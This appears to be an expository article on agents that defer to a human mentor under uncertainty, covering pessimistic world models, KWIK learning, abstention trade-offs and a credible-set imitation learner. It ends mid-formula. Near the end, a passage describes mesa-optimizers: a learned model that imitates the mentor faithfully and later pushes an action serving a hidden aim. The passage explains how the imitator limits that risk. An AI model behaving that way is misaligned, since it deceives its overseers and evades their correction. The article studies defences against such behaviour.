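# Deferring to a human mentor when plausible world models disagree about harm

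## The decision to act or ask, and what a safety guarantee has to cover

An agent that defers to a mentor chooses its own action only when it has good enough grounds to think the action harmless. Otherwise it leaves the choice to a trusted human or to a policy already known to be safe. This approach to building safe artificial agents comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by taking actions and observing the results. It matters most where some mistakes can't be repaired, as with a surgical robot or a car. In one family of proposals, the agent holds several competing models of how the world works that fit what it has seen so far, and it acts alone only if the action is acceptable under every model it still finds credible. Researchers have proved limits on how much harm such agents do and how often they ask for help. The proofs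 are easiest when the agent has few models to choose among, and the main open question is whether the limits are still meaningful when the models are rich enough for planning in the real world.

### The vocabulary

A *world model* is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for what the agent will observe after each action, given the history so far. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let a world model depend on the entire history, so it can describe a world in which the same lever does different things on different days. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all hypotheses the agent can entertain about the world or the mentor. Each hypothesis has a *prior weight*, the probability the agent gives it before any data arrive. After each observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute the *posterior weight*. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight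 by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

If a hypothesis has zero prior probability, no evidence can raise it. This is the reason for assuming *realizability*, which means that the true hypothesis is in the class and has non-zero prior weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, state that their bounds depend on this assumption. Proposals differ in what the class must contain. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, assume only that it contains the mentor's way of choosing actions, and they note that this does not guarantee anything about how good the mentor is.

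The *credible set* contains the hypotheses whose posterior weight is high enough for the agent to guard against them (the exact definition differs between proposals). The *mentor*, called the demonstrator, advisor or expert in some papers, is the human or trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent. A *query* is one request to the mentor, who then picks the action for that step only.

### Two buttons

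Most learning algorithms find out what works by trying things. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gave an early example where this fails. An agent faces two buttons. One leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to hell, where every later reward is 0 and which the agent can never leave. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which button leads where. An agent that knows which world it is in can collect a reward of 1 on every step, but one that doesn't know must still press a button, and whichever it picks, it earns nothing in one of the two worlds.

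Choosing at random hardly helps. If the agent presses the left button with probability *p*, its chance of hell is *p* in one world and 1 − *p* in the other, so in at least one world the chance is one half or more. More computing power does not help either, because the agent gets evidence about which button leads to hell only after pressing one. It can find out beforehand with a single query to a mentor who knows the buttons.

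Much of learning theory rules out the buttons by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other (ergodicity), or that someone returns the agent to the start after every episode. Another approach is to change what counts as doing well. Hutter himself suggested judging each decision against the best one available from the agent's current state, so that pressing the wrong button counts as one error. He thought this fairer to an agent that had no information to go on. It may be fairer, but by that standard an agent in hell performs perfectly from then on, because every action there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by defining *regret* as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting state for *T* steps. An agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven then has a regret of *T* − 1, close to the worst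 possible.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how much this choice matters. It studies agents that are certain to approach the best behaviour available from their current position, in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop testing options, because in some of those environments an option it gave up on would have led to more reward. The paper proves that, if the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent is therefore either destroyed or left with no means of causing its own destruction. Cohen, Catt and Hutter count the second outcome as incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way of destroying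 itself.

### Three models and a valve

An agent with a mentor still has to decide when to ask for help. Suppose an agent runs the heating plant of a large building and is deciding whether to open a valve it has never opened. It has three world models. In the radiator model, which has posterior weight 0.90, the valve feeds a spare loop of radiators and the probability of harm is 0.001. In the old-pipe model, with weight 0.08, the valve feeds a corroded pipe and the probability of harm is 0.01. In the boiler model, with weight 0.02, the valve vents a boiler under pressure and the probability of harm is 0.9. The operator allows the agent to act alone if the risk of harm is at most 2%.

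One natural rule is to average the models' predictions: 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0197, or 1.97%. That is just under the limit, so the agent opens the valve. *Pessimism* instead judges the action by the worst outcome that any model in the credible set predicts. The result then depends on how much of the posterior weight the set must cover.

| Rule | Models it takes into account | Estimated harm | Decision |
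|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | all three | 1.97% | act |
| Worst case, set covering more than 95% | radiator, old pipe | 1% | act |
| Worst case, set covering more than 99% | all three | 90% | ask |

Bengio and colleagues explain the case for the worst-case rule by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm amounts to a vote, which fails when the member who is right is in the minority. The highest estimate cannot understate the danger, because it is at least as high as the correct member's. Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so a credible set includes only those that are plausible enough, and the protection holds only while the true hypothesis is in the set.

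Pessimism over a small set can therefore be laxer than plain averaging. The set that covers 95% leaves out the boiler model, so its estimate is only 1%, about half the average. If the operator lowered the limit to 1.5%, the averaging agent would ask for help, but the pessimistic one would still open the valve.

The wider set also has a drawback. By the agent's own weights, there is a 98% chance that the valve was within the limit all along and the query was unnecessary. What the agent learns from the query depends on what the mentor does. Suppose the mentor opens the valve and nothing bad happens. The three models gave that outcome probabilities of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.1, so after multiplying and rescaling, the weights become about 0.917, 0.081 and 0.002. The radiator and old-pipe models now cover 99.8% between them, so the boiler model falls out of the set and the agent opens the valve unaided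 next time. If the mentor instead opens a different valve, one on which all three models agree, the weights stay the same, because a world model predicts what follows an action and the mentor's choice of action is not evidence about that. The agent will then ask again whenever the first valve comes up, unless it also learns about the mentor.

None of the three rules helps if all three models are wrong. The agent has no weight to adjust for a fourth possibility it never considered, and all three models can agree that turning a valve is safe when it will flood the basement.

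### Harm and queries together

A safety claim for such an agent has to bound two quantities over the same period: the harm the agent adds beyond what the mentor would have caused, and the number of queries it makes. Either is trivial to control alone, because an agent that always asks adds no harm, and one that never asks makes no queries but risks causing harm. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) acknowledge in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that an imitator that queried at every step would satisfy their safety theorems, which become interesting only alongside a separate theorem that queries die away. Plaut and colleagues decided against combining the two quantities into one score because it is unclear how many queries a unit of harm is worth.

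The two also conflict, and sometimes no agent can keep both low. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves this for agents whose queries are *sublinear*, meaning that the share of steps with a query goes to zero as the run gets longer. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any such agent has a worst case in which catastrophe becomes nearly certain over a long enough run, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided it. The proof divides the possible situations into more sections than the agent has queries. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. The paper also shows that both quantities can be controlled when the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, and much of the later theory is about what "simple enough" has to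 mean.

Sublinear growth is a sensible target for the number of queries but a poor one for the risk of irreversible harm. If each step carries some risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of surviving the run is the product of its chances of surviving each step. Suppose the risk per step is 1/√*T* in a run of *T* steps. Over 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step and the chance of surviving the run is about 10<sup>−44</sup>. Over a million steps, the risk per step is ten times lower, but survival is even less likely. Even a risk of 1/*T* per step leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving the run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total added risk to go to zero, whereas ordinary learning theory requires this only of the average per step.

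All of this measures the agent against its mentor, so if the mentor will eventually open the boiler valve, an agent that matches the mentor still meets its guarantee.

### Bounds in the limit, finite bounds and empty ones

The weakest kind of guarantee holds only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's probability of asking goes to zero, and that its performance comes to at least match the mentor's, as time goes to infinity. An agent that asked at every step for a billion steps and never again would satisfy the statement about queries just as well. The authors say that they would have preferred finite bounds. They know of none on performance in environments this general, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy, and traps such as the wrong button rule out general bounds on regret. (Their result about avoiding unprecedented events is different: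 it covers every step of the agent's life.)

A finite-time bound applies to a stated number of steps. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has such bounds on regret and queries, and both grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring the constants and other factors, which depend on the application, we can calculate that a million steps would allow queries on about 3% of them with one dimension and 53% with ten. Reducing the ten-dimensional figure to 1% would take 10<sup>44</sup> steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large.

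At that point a finite bound is becoming an empty one. A limit on queries provides no guarantee if it exceeds the number of steps the agent will ever take, and neither does a limit above 1 on the probability of harm. Hutter worked through a case where the best possible bound is empty. Exactly one output out of a very large number is correct, and an agent can find it only by trying them in turn. In the worst world, any agent makes about 2<sup>*K*</sup> errors, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. For *K* = 100 that is about 10<sup>30</sup> errors, so an agent making a billion attempts a second could be wrong every time for forty trillion years and still be within the bound. Hutter calls this bound trivial because nobody runs a system for anywhere near that long.

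He also saw how such a bound might be made useful. The exponent depends on how many bits are still needed to describe the environment after the agent has seen some data, so if early experience supplies most of the hundred bits, the exponent is small for the rest of the agent's life. Cohen and Hutter make a similar suggestion about prior weight. If the mentor chooses the first *N* actions and the posterior at the end of that period becomes the new prior, the true world model may have a respectable weight when the agent starts acting on its own, however small its weight was at first. Those *N* actions have to be included in the query count.

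## Learning when to say "I don't know"

The agent with the valve had to weigh models that gave different probabilities of harm. The question of when to ask is easier to study if every hypothesis makes definite predictions, because one wrong prediction then rules a hypothesis out. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out KWIK, the standard framework for learners that may say "I don't know" but must be accurate whenever they answer. A KWIK learner only makes predictions, but we can easily turn it into an agent with a mentor by having it predict whether an action is acceptable and query the mentor whenever it says "I don't know".

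### The rules of a run

Before a run starts, the learner receives the hypothesis class and two numbers, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis from the class. At each step the adversary presents an input, and the learner either predicts the output or says "I don't know". It has to meet two requirements:

- Every prediction must be within ε of the true output. One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
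- The number of "I don't know" answers over the whole run must stay within a limit that depends on ε and δ. Ideally this limit is a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The learner sees the true output, or a noisy version of it, only after saying "I don't know". When it makes a prediction, it gets no feedback.

KWIK learning includes an adversary because an agent's own actions affect what it meets next. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an older framework, assumes that all inputs come from one fixed distribution, which fails when an agent walks into a new building. The mistake-bound model, also older, allows an adversary, but it requires the learner to answer every time and counts the errors. KWIK learning allows an adversary but no errors. Its limit on "I don't know" answers also doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, so a limit of 89 stays the same whether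 the agent works for a day or a century.

### Asking only when the survivors disagree

If the class is finite and the observations are free of noise, a very simple method called the enumeration algorithm meets both requirements:

1. Keep a list of every hypothesis that no observation has refuted (the *version space*).
2. When an input arrives, work out what each hypothesis on the list predicts.
3. If they all agree, give that prediction.
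4. If they disagree, say "I don't know", look at the true output and delete every hypothesis that predicted something else.

Li and colleagues use a bar as an example. A fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. The owner knows this rule but not who the two patrons are. With three patrons, Ann, Bo and Cy, there are six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the two roles. Suppose Ann and Bo come in on the first night. The two hypotheses with Cy as the peacemaker predict a fight and the other four predict a quiet night, so the owner says "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which rules out those four. If Ann and Cy come in on the second night, both remaining hypotheses predict peace, so the owner can predict it with certainty without knowing whether Ann or Bo is the instigator. If Ann comes alone on the third night, the two hypotheses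 make different predictions again, and the outcome shows who the instigator is.

The limit on "I don't know" answers follows from step 4. The learner abstains only when the list contains at least two different predictions, so whatever the true output is, at least one hypothesis was wrong and the learner deletes it. The true hypothesis is never deleted, so a class of *N* hypotheses can lose at most *N* − 1, and the learner abstains at most *N* − 1 times. In a bar with ten patrons there are 90 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 89 times. An owner who memorised the outcome for each possible group might abstain 1,024 times.

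The proof that the predictions are correct assumes realizability. If the true hypothesis is among the survivors, any prediction they all agree on is correct. If it isn't, they may agree on something false, as the three valve models could. Under the definition of KWIK learning, the limit on abstentions must hold even then, although accuracy is no longer required. An agent with the wrong hypotheses therefore has the same limit on questions as an agent with the right ones, and nothing corrects it after it stops asking.

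The learner may not even find out that its hypotheses are wrong. Li and colleagues point out that if its list of surviving hypotheses became empty, the learner could infer that the truth lies outside the class. With yes-or-no outputs, however, the list can never become empty, because the learner sees an output only when the surviving hypotheses disagree. Some then predict "yes" and others "no", so at least one survives either way.

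### The gap between mistakes and questions

A learner that must always answer can do far better than *N* − 1 if a few errors are tolerable. It predicts whatever the majority of the surviving hypotheses predict. Each time it is wrong, at least half of those hypotheses were wrong and are deleted, so it makes at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* mistakes. With a million hypotheses, that is at most 19 mistakes, while the enumeration algorithm may have to say "I don't know" 999,999 times.

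*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an extreme example of this gap. The inputs are the 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, and exactly one has the answer "yes". A learner that always says "no" makes one mistake, from which it learns which string is special. A KWIK learner can't say "no" to a string it has never seen, because that string might be the special one. In the worst case it says "I don't know" to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 strings before it can infer the last one by elimination. For *n* = 30, an agent that met one new string every second could be asking for 34 years.

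No KWIK algorithm can avoid this, because seeing an ordinary string gives the learner no information about which of the others is special. Whether the single mistake is acceptable depends entirely on how much harm it does. If the strings are boiler settings and the special one makes the boiler explode, a learner that always says "no danger" will make only one mistake, but that mistake will destroy the boiler.

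| Hypothesis class | Mistakes if the learner must always answer | "I don't know" answers if it may never be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite class of *N* hypotheses | at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* | at most *N* − 1 |
| One special string among 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 1 | up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 |
| "Yes" only if every feature in some unknown subset of *n* is present | at most *n* + 1 | can be on the order of 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> or more |

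The agent may have to ask many questions even without a malicious adversary. Suppose a tank is safe up to some unknown pressure between 0 and 1,023 units, and each day the operator proposes a pressure one unit higher than the day before. The new pressure is too high under only one of the remaining hypotheses, the one that puts the limit at yesterday's level. The agent has to ask the mentor, and if the mentor confirms that the pressure is safe, the agent rules out only that hypothesis. If every level turns out to be safe, it asks 1,023 times. An agent that could choose its own questions could halve the range with each one and would need only ten.

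### Coins and straight lines

Noise makes learning slower, because one surprising observation no longer refutes anything. The simplest case is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. The learner says "I don't know" for the first *T* tosses, records the share of heads, and gives that share as its answer from then on. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share is off by more than ε is at most 2e<sup>−2*T*ε²</sup>. Setting this equal to δ gives

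*T* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, that is 185 tosses. For an accuracy of 0.01, it is 18,445. The operator in the valve example allowed a 2% risk of harm. To check such a limit to within one percentage point by trial alone, an agent would need over 18,000 trials of an action that might cause the harm. It has to learn about rare disasters from the mentor instead, or from hypotheses that connect the disaster to things it can safely observe.

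Li and colleagues also show how to choose between two hypotheses that predict probabilities. When their predictions differ by more than ε, the learner says "I don't know", records the outcome and adds each hypothesis's squared error to its running total. After 8 ln(3/δ)/ε² disagreements, it can discard the hypothesis with the larger total. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 3,300 abstentions to separate a single pair, compared with one in the noise-free case. That many are needed when the two predictions are barely ε apart. The learner would separate hypotheses as far apart as the radiator and boiler models much sooner.

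An infinite class can be easy to learn, as linear functions are. In an example from the same paper, an agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three routes. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, but the agent doesn't know them. It takes the middle route and learns that an edge with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A learner that simply fits the data might settle on the weights (1, 1, 1). It would then estimate the costs of the top, middle and bottom routes at 14, 13 and 14 and take the middle one forever, although the top route actually costs 12.

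The KWIK learner instead works out which costs the data determine. An edge on the bottom route has features (0, 1, 1), which is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), so it must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The top route has edges with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the observed lists produces, so the learner says "I don't know" for their cost. Each "I don't know" adds a list that is independent of the earlier ones. At most *d* lists of *d* features can be independent, so the learner abstains at most *d* times even though there are infinitely many possible weights.

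With noise, the limit that Li and colleagues report grows as *d*<sup>3</sup>/ε<sup>4</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, reduced the dependence on *d* from cubic to roughly linear. Their learner scores how poorly past observations cover the new input and abstains when the score is above a threshold. Halving the permitted error can still multiply the limit by about sixteen. Some of this growth may come from allowing for an adversary who reacts to the learner. Balsubramani's (2015) survey, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, cites a limit of about *d*/ε<sup>2</sup> when the adversary can't react.

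A designer who isn't sure which kind of function is right can combine several KWIK learners, with or without noise. In the noise-free case, the combined learner abstains if any of them abstains or if two of them disagree, and it drops any that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the output is either the distance from an unknown point on a line or a linear function of the input, and the learner has seen that input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4. The only distance function that fits is the distance from 4, which predicts 3 for input 1, while the only linear function that fits predicts 5/3. The learner therefore says "I don't know" a third time, sees that the answer is 3, and drops the linear function. Uncertainty about the kind of function adds relatively few abstentions here, because the learners' separate limits on abstentions add up instead of multiplying.

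### Exploring the unknown instead of asking about it

KWIK learning grew out of algorithms that explore what they don't know instead of asking for help. R-max, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2002, tracks which actions it has tried often enough to predict their results. When it plans, it assumes that every other action leads to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore tries unfamiliar actions, and either gets the reward or learns more about what those actions do. In the route example, it provisionally assumes that the unknown edges have zero cost, tries the top route on its second trip and finds that this route has the lowest cost.

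This works well where nothing can go permanently wrong. Walsh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, agents built this way take only a polynomial number of poor steps. They also tested six learners on a simulated stock market with three sectors of two stocks each. Their KWIK-based agents learned the rewards faster than the alternatives, and an agent that explored by occasionally acting at random failed to find the correct model in 250 steps.

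In the heating plant, R-max would open the valve because it was unfamiliar. Its guarantee would still hold after the explosion, because it counts the steps on which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best one available, and in a trap every policy is equally good. A designer can use KWIK theory to detect that the agent doesn't know something, but must decide separately whether the agent should then explore or ask.

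### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues looked for a compromise between making 19 mistakes and asking a million questions. Suppose the learner may make one mistake. On each input, it counts the surviving hypotheses that give the minority answer. If there are fewer than √*N*, it gives the majority answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Every "I don't know" then removes at least √*N* hypotheses, so there can be at most √*N* of them before the first mistake. A mistake means that the minority was right, so fewer than √*N* hypotheses remain, and the enumeration algorithm can finish with fewer than √*N* further questions. The learner therefore says "I don't know" at most 2√*N* times, or 2,000 times for a million hypotheses. If *k* mistakes are allowed, the maximum is (*k* + 1)*N*<sup>1/(*k*+1)</sup>.

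The paper compares this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to test every floor in order from the bottom, but with two eggs about 14 drops are enough for a building of 100 floors. A broken egg stands for a mistake, and an agent facing irreversible harm has only one egg. The reduction also comes from overruling small minorities, which is how the averaging agent in the valve example ignored the boiler model.

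One of the paper's algorithms, though, makes only harmless mistakes. Suppose there are *n* ingredients, an unknown set of which are toxic, and a mixture is dangerous if it contains any toxic ingredient. The algorithm asks about a mixture when exactly one ingredient is in doubt and the rest are known to be harmless. If two or more are in doubt and none is known to be toxic, it calls the mixture dangerous. Its only mistakes are therefore false alarms. Each false alarm shows that at least two more ingredients are harmless, so with 20 ingredients there are at most ten.

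An agent learns from a false alarm only if somebody tells it afterwards that the alarm was false. Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner sees the truth after every answer, but if an agent refuses to make a mixture, nobody finds out whether the mixture was safe. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where abstaining adds a fixed loss *c* and the learner sees the truth only when it makes a prediction. This describes an agent that can decline a task but has no mentor to take it over. For *K* candidate rules and *T* steps, the paper's algorithm keeps the total loss within √(2(*c*² + 1)*T* ln *K*) of the best rule's. With 100 rules, 10,000 steps and *c* = 0.1, that bound still allows extra loss equivalent to about 300 mistakes.

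### When no hypothesis is exactly right

The formula of Sayedi and colleagues depends only on the number of hypotheses, so it doesn't improve when the class has helpful structure. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, treat learning as a game against the adversary and work out the best strategy for any class with yes-or-no answers, including infinite ones. Their algorithm calculates how many more mistakes and abstentions the adversary could force after each possible reply ("yes", "no" or "I don't know") and picks the reply with the smallest number.

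Some classes allow no trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. Suppose there are infinitely many possible inputs and at most *l* of them are special. A learner allowed *l* mistakes never needs to abstain, but one allowed only *l* − 1 can be forced to abstain any number of times. So if at most one of infinitely many actions is catastrophic, and nothing distinguishes it in advance, no finite number of queries is guaranteed to be enough for an agent that must never be wrong.

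Zhang and Chaudhuri also drop realizability in a limited way, by letting the truth differ from the best hypothesis on up to *l* inputs. Even with just one hypothesis in the class, a learner that may make fewer than *l* mistakes can then be forced to abstain without limit, because any new input might be one of the exceptions. If it may make *l* mistakes or more, a finite class again has a finite limit. These are the limits for a million hypotheses:

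| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" answers if one hypothesis is exactly right | Mistakes and "I don't know" answers together, if the best hypothesis may have one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | no finite limit |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5.4 million |
| 2 | 300 | 8,155 |
| 3 | 126 | 1,087 |
| 5 | 60 | 258 |

The figures are upper limits, and the true figure for a particular class may be much lower. But the limit for zero mistakes can't be lowered in general, and that limit applies when harm is irreversible.

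Li and colleagues left open the case without realizability. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) address it by allowing the learner's best available model some approximation error. They show that an efficient learner in this sense still produces an efficient reinforcement learner, though learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Their approach suits an agent for which a slightly inaccurate model is good enough, but no small tolerance would cover the error of a model that is accurate everywhere except at the boiler valve.

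### Unanimity and ambiguity

Khani, Rinard and Liang apply the unanimity rule to semantic parsing, which means translating sentences into formal expressions that a computer can process, in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision* (2016). Their program translates a sentence only if every mapping consistent with its training examples gives the same result. There are infinitely many such mappings, but they are linear, so the program needs to compare only two of them, one chosen at random. If the examples don't determine the translation, the two mappings will almost certainly give different results. The program leaves some sentences untranslated, and its translations are guaranteed to be correct only if the family of mappings contains a correct one.

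In the same year, Taylor and colleagues included the idea in a research agenda for AI safety, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called the problem *inductive ambiguity identification*: how to train a system to notice, and report to its operators, when the training data leave the right classification of a new case badly underdetermined. Suppose a system has learned the concept of harm from cases in which somebody was injured, and is now considering an action that would destroy an empty forest. "Harm means injury to people" and "harm means damage to living things" both fit everything it has seen. The system would ask its operators if it kept both hypotheses, but would act without asking if it kept only the simpler one. The enumeration algorithm solves this problem for a short list of candidate concepts, but when the class of concepts is very flexible, the ones that fit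 the data may disagree about almost every new case.

Language models fall far short of the KWIK standard. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) cite research in which even the best models misjudge their own competence more than one time in five, and they use reinforcement learning to improve the models' self-knowledge. Better self-assessment would make a model's requests for help more useful, but under KWIK, a single wrong answer fails the whole run. The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues (2025) are closer to KWIK learning, except that the learner sees the mentor's choice of action instead of the true output. They cover situations that vary continuously, but their limit on queries grows with the length of the run, while a KWIK limit is fixed from the start.

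## Copying the mentor only where credible models of the mentor agree

A KWIK learner assumes that every question has a true output, but a human mentor may not supply one, because the same person can choose differently in the same situation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that learns how likely the mentor is to take each action and copies the mentor only as far as its credible models agree on those probabilities.

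All of this agent's hypotheses are models of the mentor. It doesn't need a world model, because if it chooses actions as the mentor would, it gets the mentor's results even if it can't predict them. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so that, for example, a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Here the environment never restarts, and both it and the mentor's behavior may depend on the whole history. The main assumption is realizability, which means that the agent's list of models, finite or countably infinite, includes a correct model of the mentor.

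### The credible set and the rule for acting

The agent ranks its models by posterior weight. A number α between 0 and 1 decides how far down the list it looks. The model in *n*th place belongs to the credible set if

*w*<sub>*n*</sub> ≥ α(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>),

so its weight must be at least α times the summed weight of all models at least as likely, itself included. Suppose three models have weights 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With α = 0.05, the second model needs a weight of at least 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 and gets in, while the third needs 0.05 and doesn't. With α = 0.01, all three get in. The set never has more than 1/α members, because the *n*th model holds at most one *n*th of the sum, so the agent compares finitely many models even if the class is infinite.

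At each step the agent does the following:

1. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any credible model gives to the mentor's taking it.
2. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
3. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it queries the mentor, who picks the action.
4. After a query, it updates the weights on the mentor's choice. After acting alone it leaves them as they were, because its own choices are not evidence about the mentor.

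Here is the rule for two credible models and two actions:

| | Left | Right | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A of the mentor | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model B of the mentor | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| What the agent does | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If model A is correct, the mentor goes left on 70% of the queries, so the total probability of going left is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64, and the probability of going right is 0.36. This split is slightly more even than the mentor's own, and the difference disappears as model B loses weight.

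The rule distinguishes a mentor who is unpredictable from one the agent doesn't yet know. If both models gave each action a probability of 0.5, the agent would never ask and would choose at random, as the mentor does. If model A were certain of left and model B certain of right, the lowest probability for each action would be zero and the agent would always ask, which is what the enumeration algorithm does.

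### Keeping the true model in the set

Everything else depends on the true model staying credible. Cohen and colleagues prove that it remains credible for the agent's whole life with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the true model's prior weight.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true model's weight. Suppose model A is true and both models start at 0.5, so the reciprocal is 2. If the mentor goes left, A's weight rises to 0.583 and the reciprocal falls to 1.71. If the mentor goes right, the weight falls to 0.375 and the reciprocal rises to 2.67. The expected reciprocal after the query is 0.7 × 1.71 + 0.3 × 2.67 = 2, the same as before. For any class of models, the same calculation shows that the reciprocal never rises on average. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in *c* chance of ever multiplying her money by *c*, and the same limit applies to the reciprocal. The true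 model leaves the set only if its weight falls from *w* to α or lower, which multiplies the reciprocal by at least *w*/α, so the chance that it ever leaves is at most α/*w*.

With *w* = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the chance of losing the true model is at most 1%. The designer therefore wants α well below *w*, but a designer who needs an imitator doesn't know which model is true, and so has to estimate *w*. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that estimate, but give no general advice on how to make it.

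### Why the queries thin out

Let θ<sub>*t*</sub> be the probability that the agent queries at step *t*, and |*A*| the number of actions. The theorem on queries limits the expected sum of the cubes of these probabilities over an infinite run:

E[θ<sub>1</sub>³ + θ<sub>2</sub>³ + …] ≤ *S*, where *S* = |*A*| α<sup>−3</sup> (24/*w* + 12).

The cubes appear because the agent sees the mentor's choice only when it asks, which happens with probability θ. If it saw the choice at every step, a result about Bayesian prediction would limit the sum of the squared disagreements among its credible models. The extra factor of θ turns the squares into cubes.

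A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many queries. If θ<sub>*t*</sub> were 1/√*t*, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, yet the agent would make about 2,000 queries in a million steps and would never stop asking altogether. The sum does limit how fast the queries accumulate. The cube of an average is never larger than the average of the cubes, so over *T* steps

(expected queries / *T*)³ ≤ *S*/*T*, and therefore expected queries ≤ *S*<sup>1/3</sup> *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

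This bound is sublinear in the number of steps. If *S* were 1,000, the agent would make at most 100,000 queries in its first million steps (10% of steps) and at most 10 million in its first billion (1%).

The bound is uninformative while *T* is smaller than *S*, because it then permits more queries than there are steps. For the two models above, with two actions, equal prior weights and α = 0.005, *S* is 960 million. So even an agent that only has to tell two mentors apart must run for about a billion steps before the theorem rules out a query at every step.

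### How far the agent can stray from the mentor

Write *m*(*a*) for the true probability that the mentor takes action *a*. While the true model is credible, the agent's own probability of taking *a* is at most *m*(*a*), because it is the lowest number on a list that includes *m*(*a*). Queries add θ*m*(*a*), since the mentor then picks *a* with the true probability. In total,

probability that *a* happens ≤ *m*(*a*) + θ*m*(*a*) = (1 + θ) *m*(*a*).

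In the two-model example, the total for right was 0.36, which is 1.2 × 0.3. No action becomes more than twice as likely as it would be under the mentor, and an action the mentor never takes still has zero probability.

This also limits the damage a bad hypothesis can do. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing their result, the researchers stressed what it means for mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that pursue goals of their own. If one of the agent's models predicts the mentor perfectly for a year and then predicts an action that would serve a hidden aim, an agent that followed its best model might take that action. The imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any model in its set assigns. A hostile model can therefore make it act less and ask the mentor more, but can't make any action more likely than it would be under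 the mentor, as long as the true model is in the set. The researchers presented this as a starting point for dealing with such models and did not claim that they would be easy to eliminate in practice.

The factor 1 + θ applies to a single step, and over a run the factors multiply. An agent that queries with probability 1% at each of 1,000 steps makes only ten queries on average, but 1.01<sup>1000</sup> is about 21,000, so a sequence of events with a probability of one in a million under the mentor could have a probability of 2% under the agent. (This comparison needs a further assumption, which the paper calls fairness: neither the environment nor the mentor responds differently according to who chose an action. Clients who resented automated advice would break it.)

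Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about any bad event within *T* steps. If the event has probability *p* when the mentor acts throughout, then with the agent the probability that it happens while the true model stays credible is at most

[*Q* / (3*W*(*Q* / (3*p*<sup>1/3</sup>)))]³, where *Q* = *S*<sup>1/3</sup> *T*<sup>2/3</sup>

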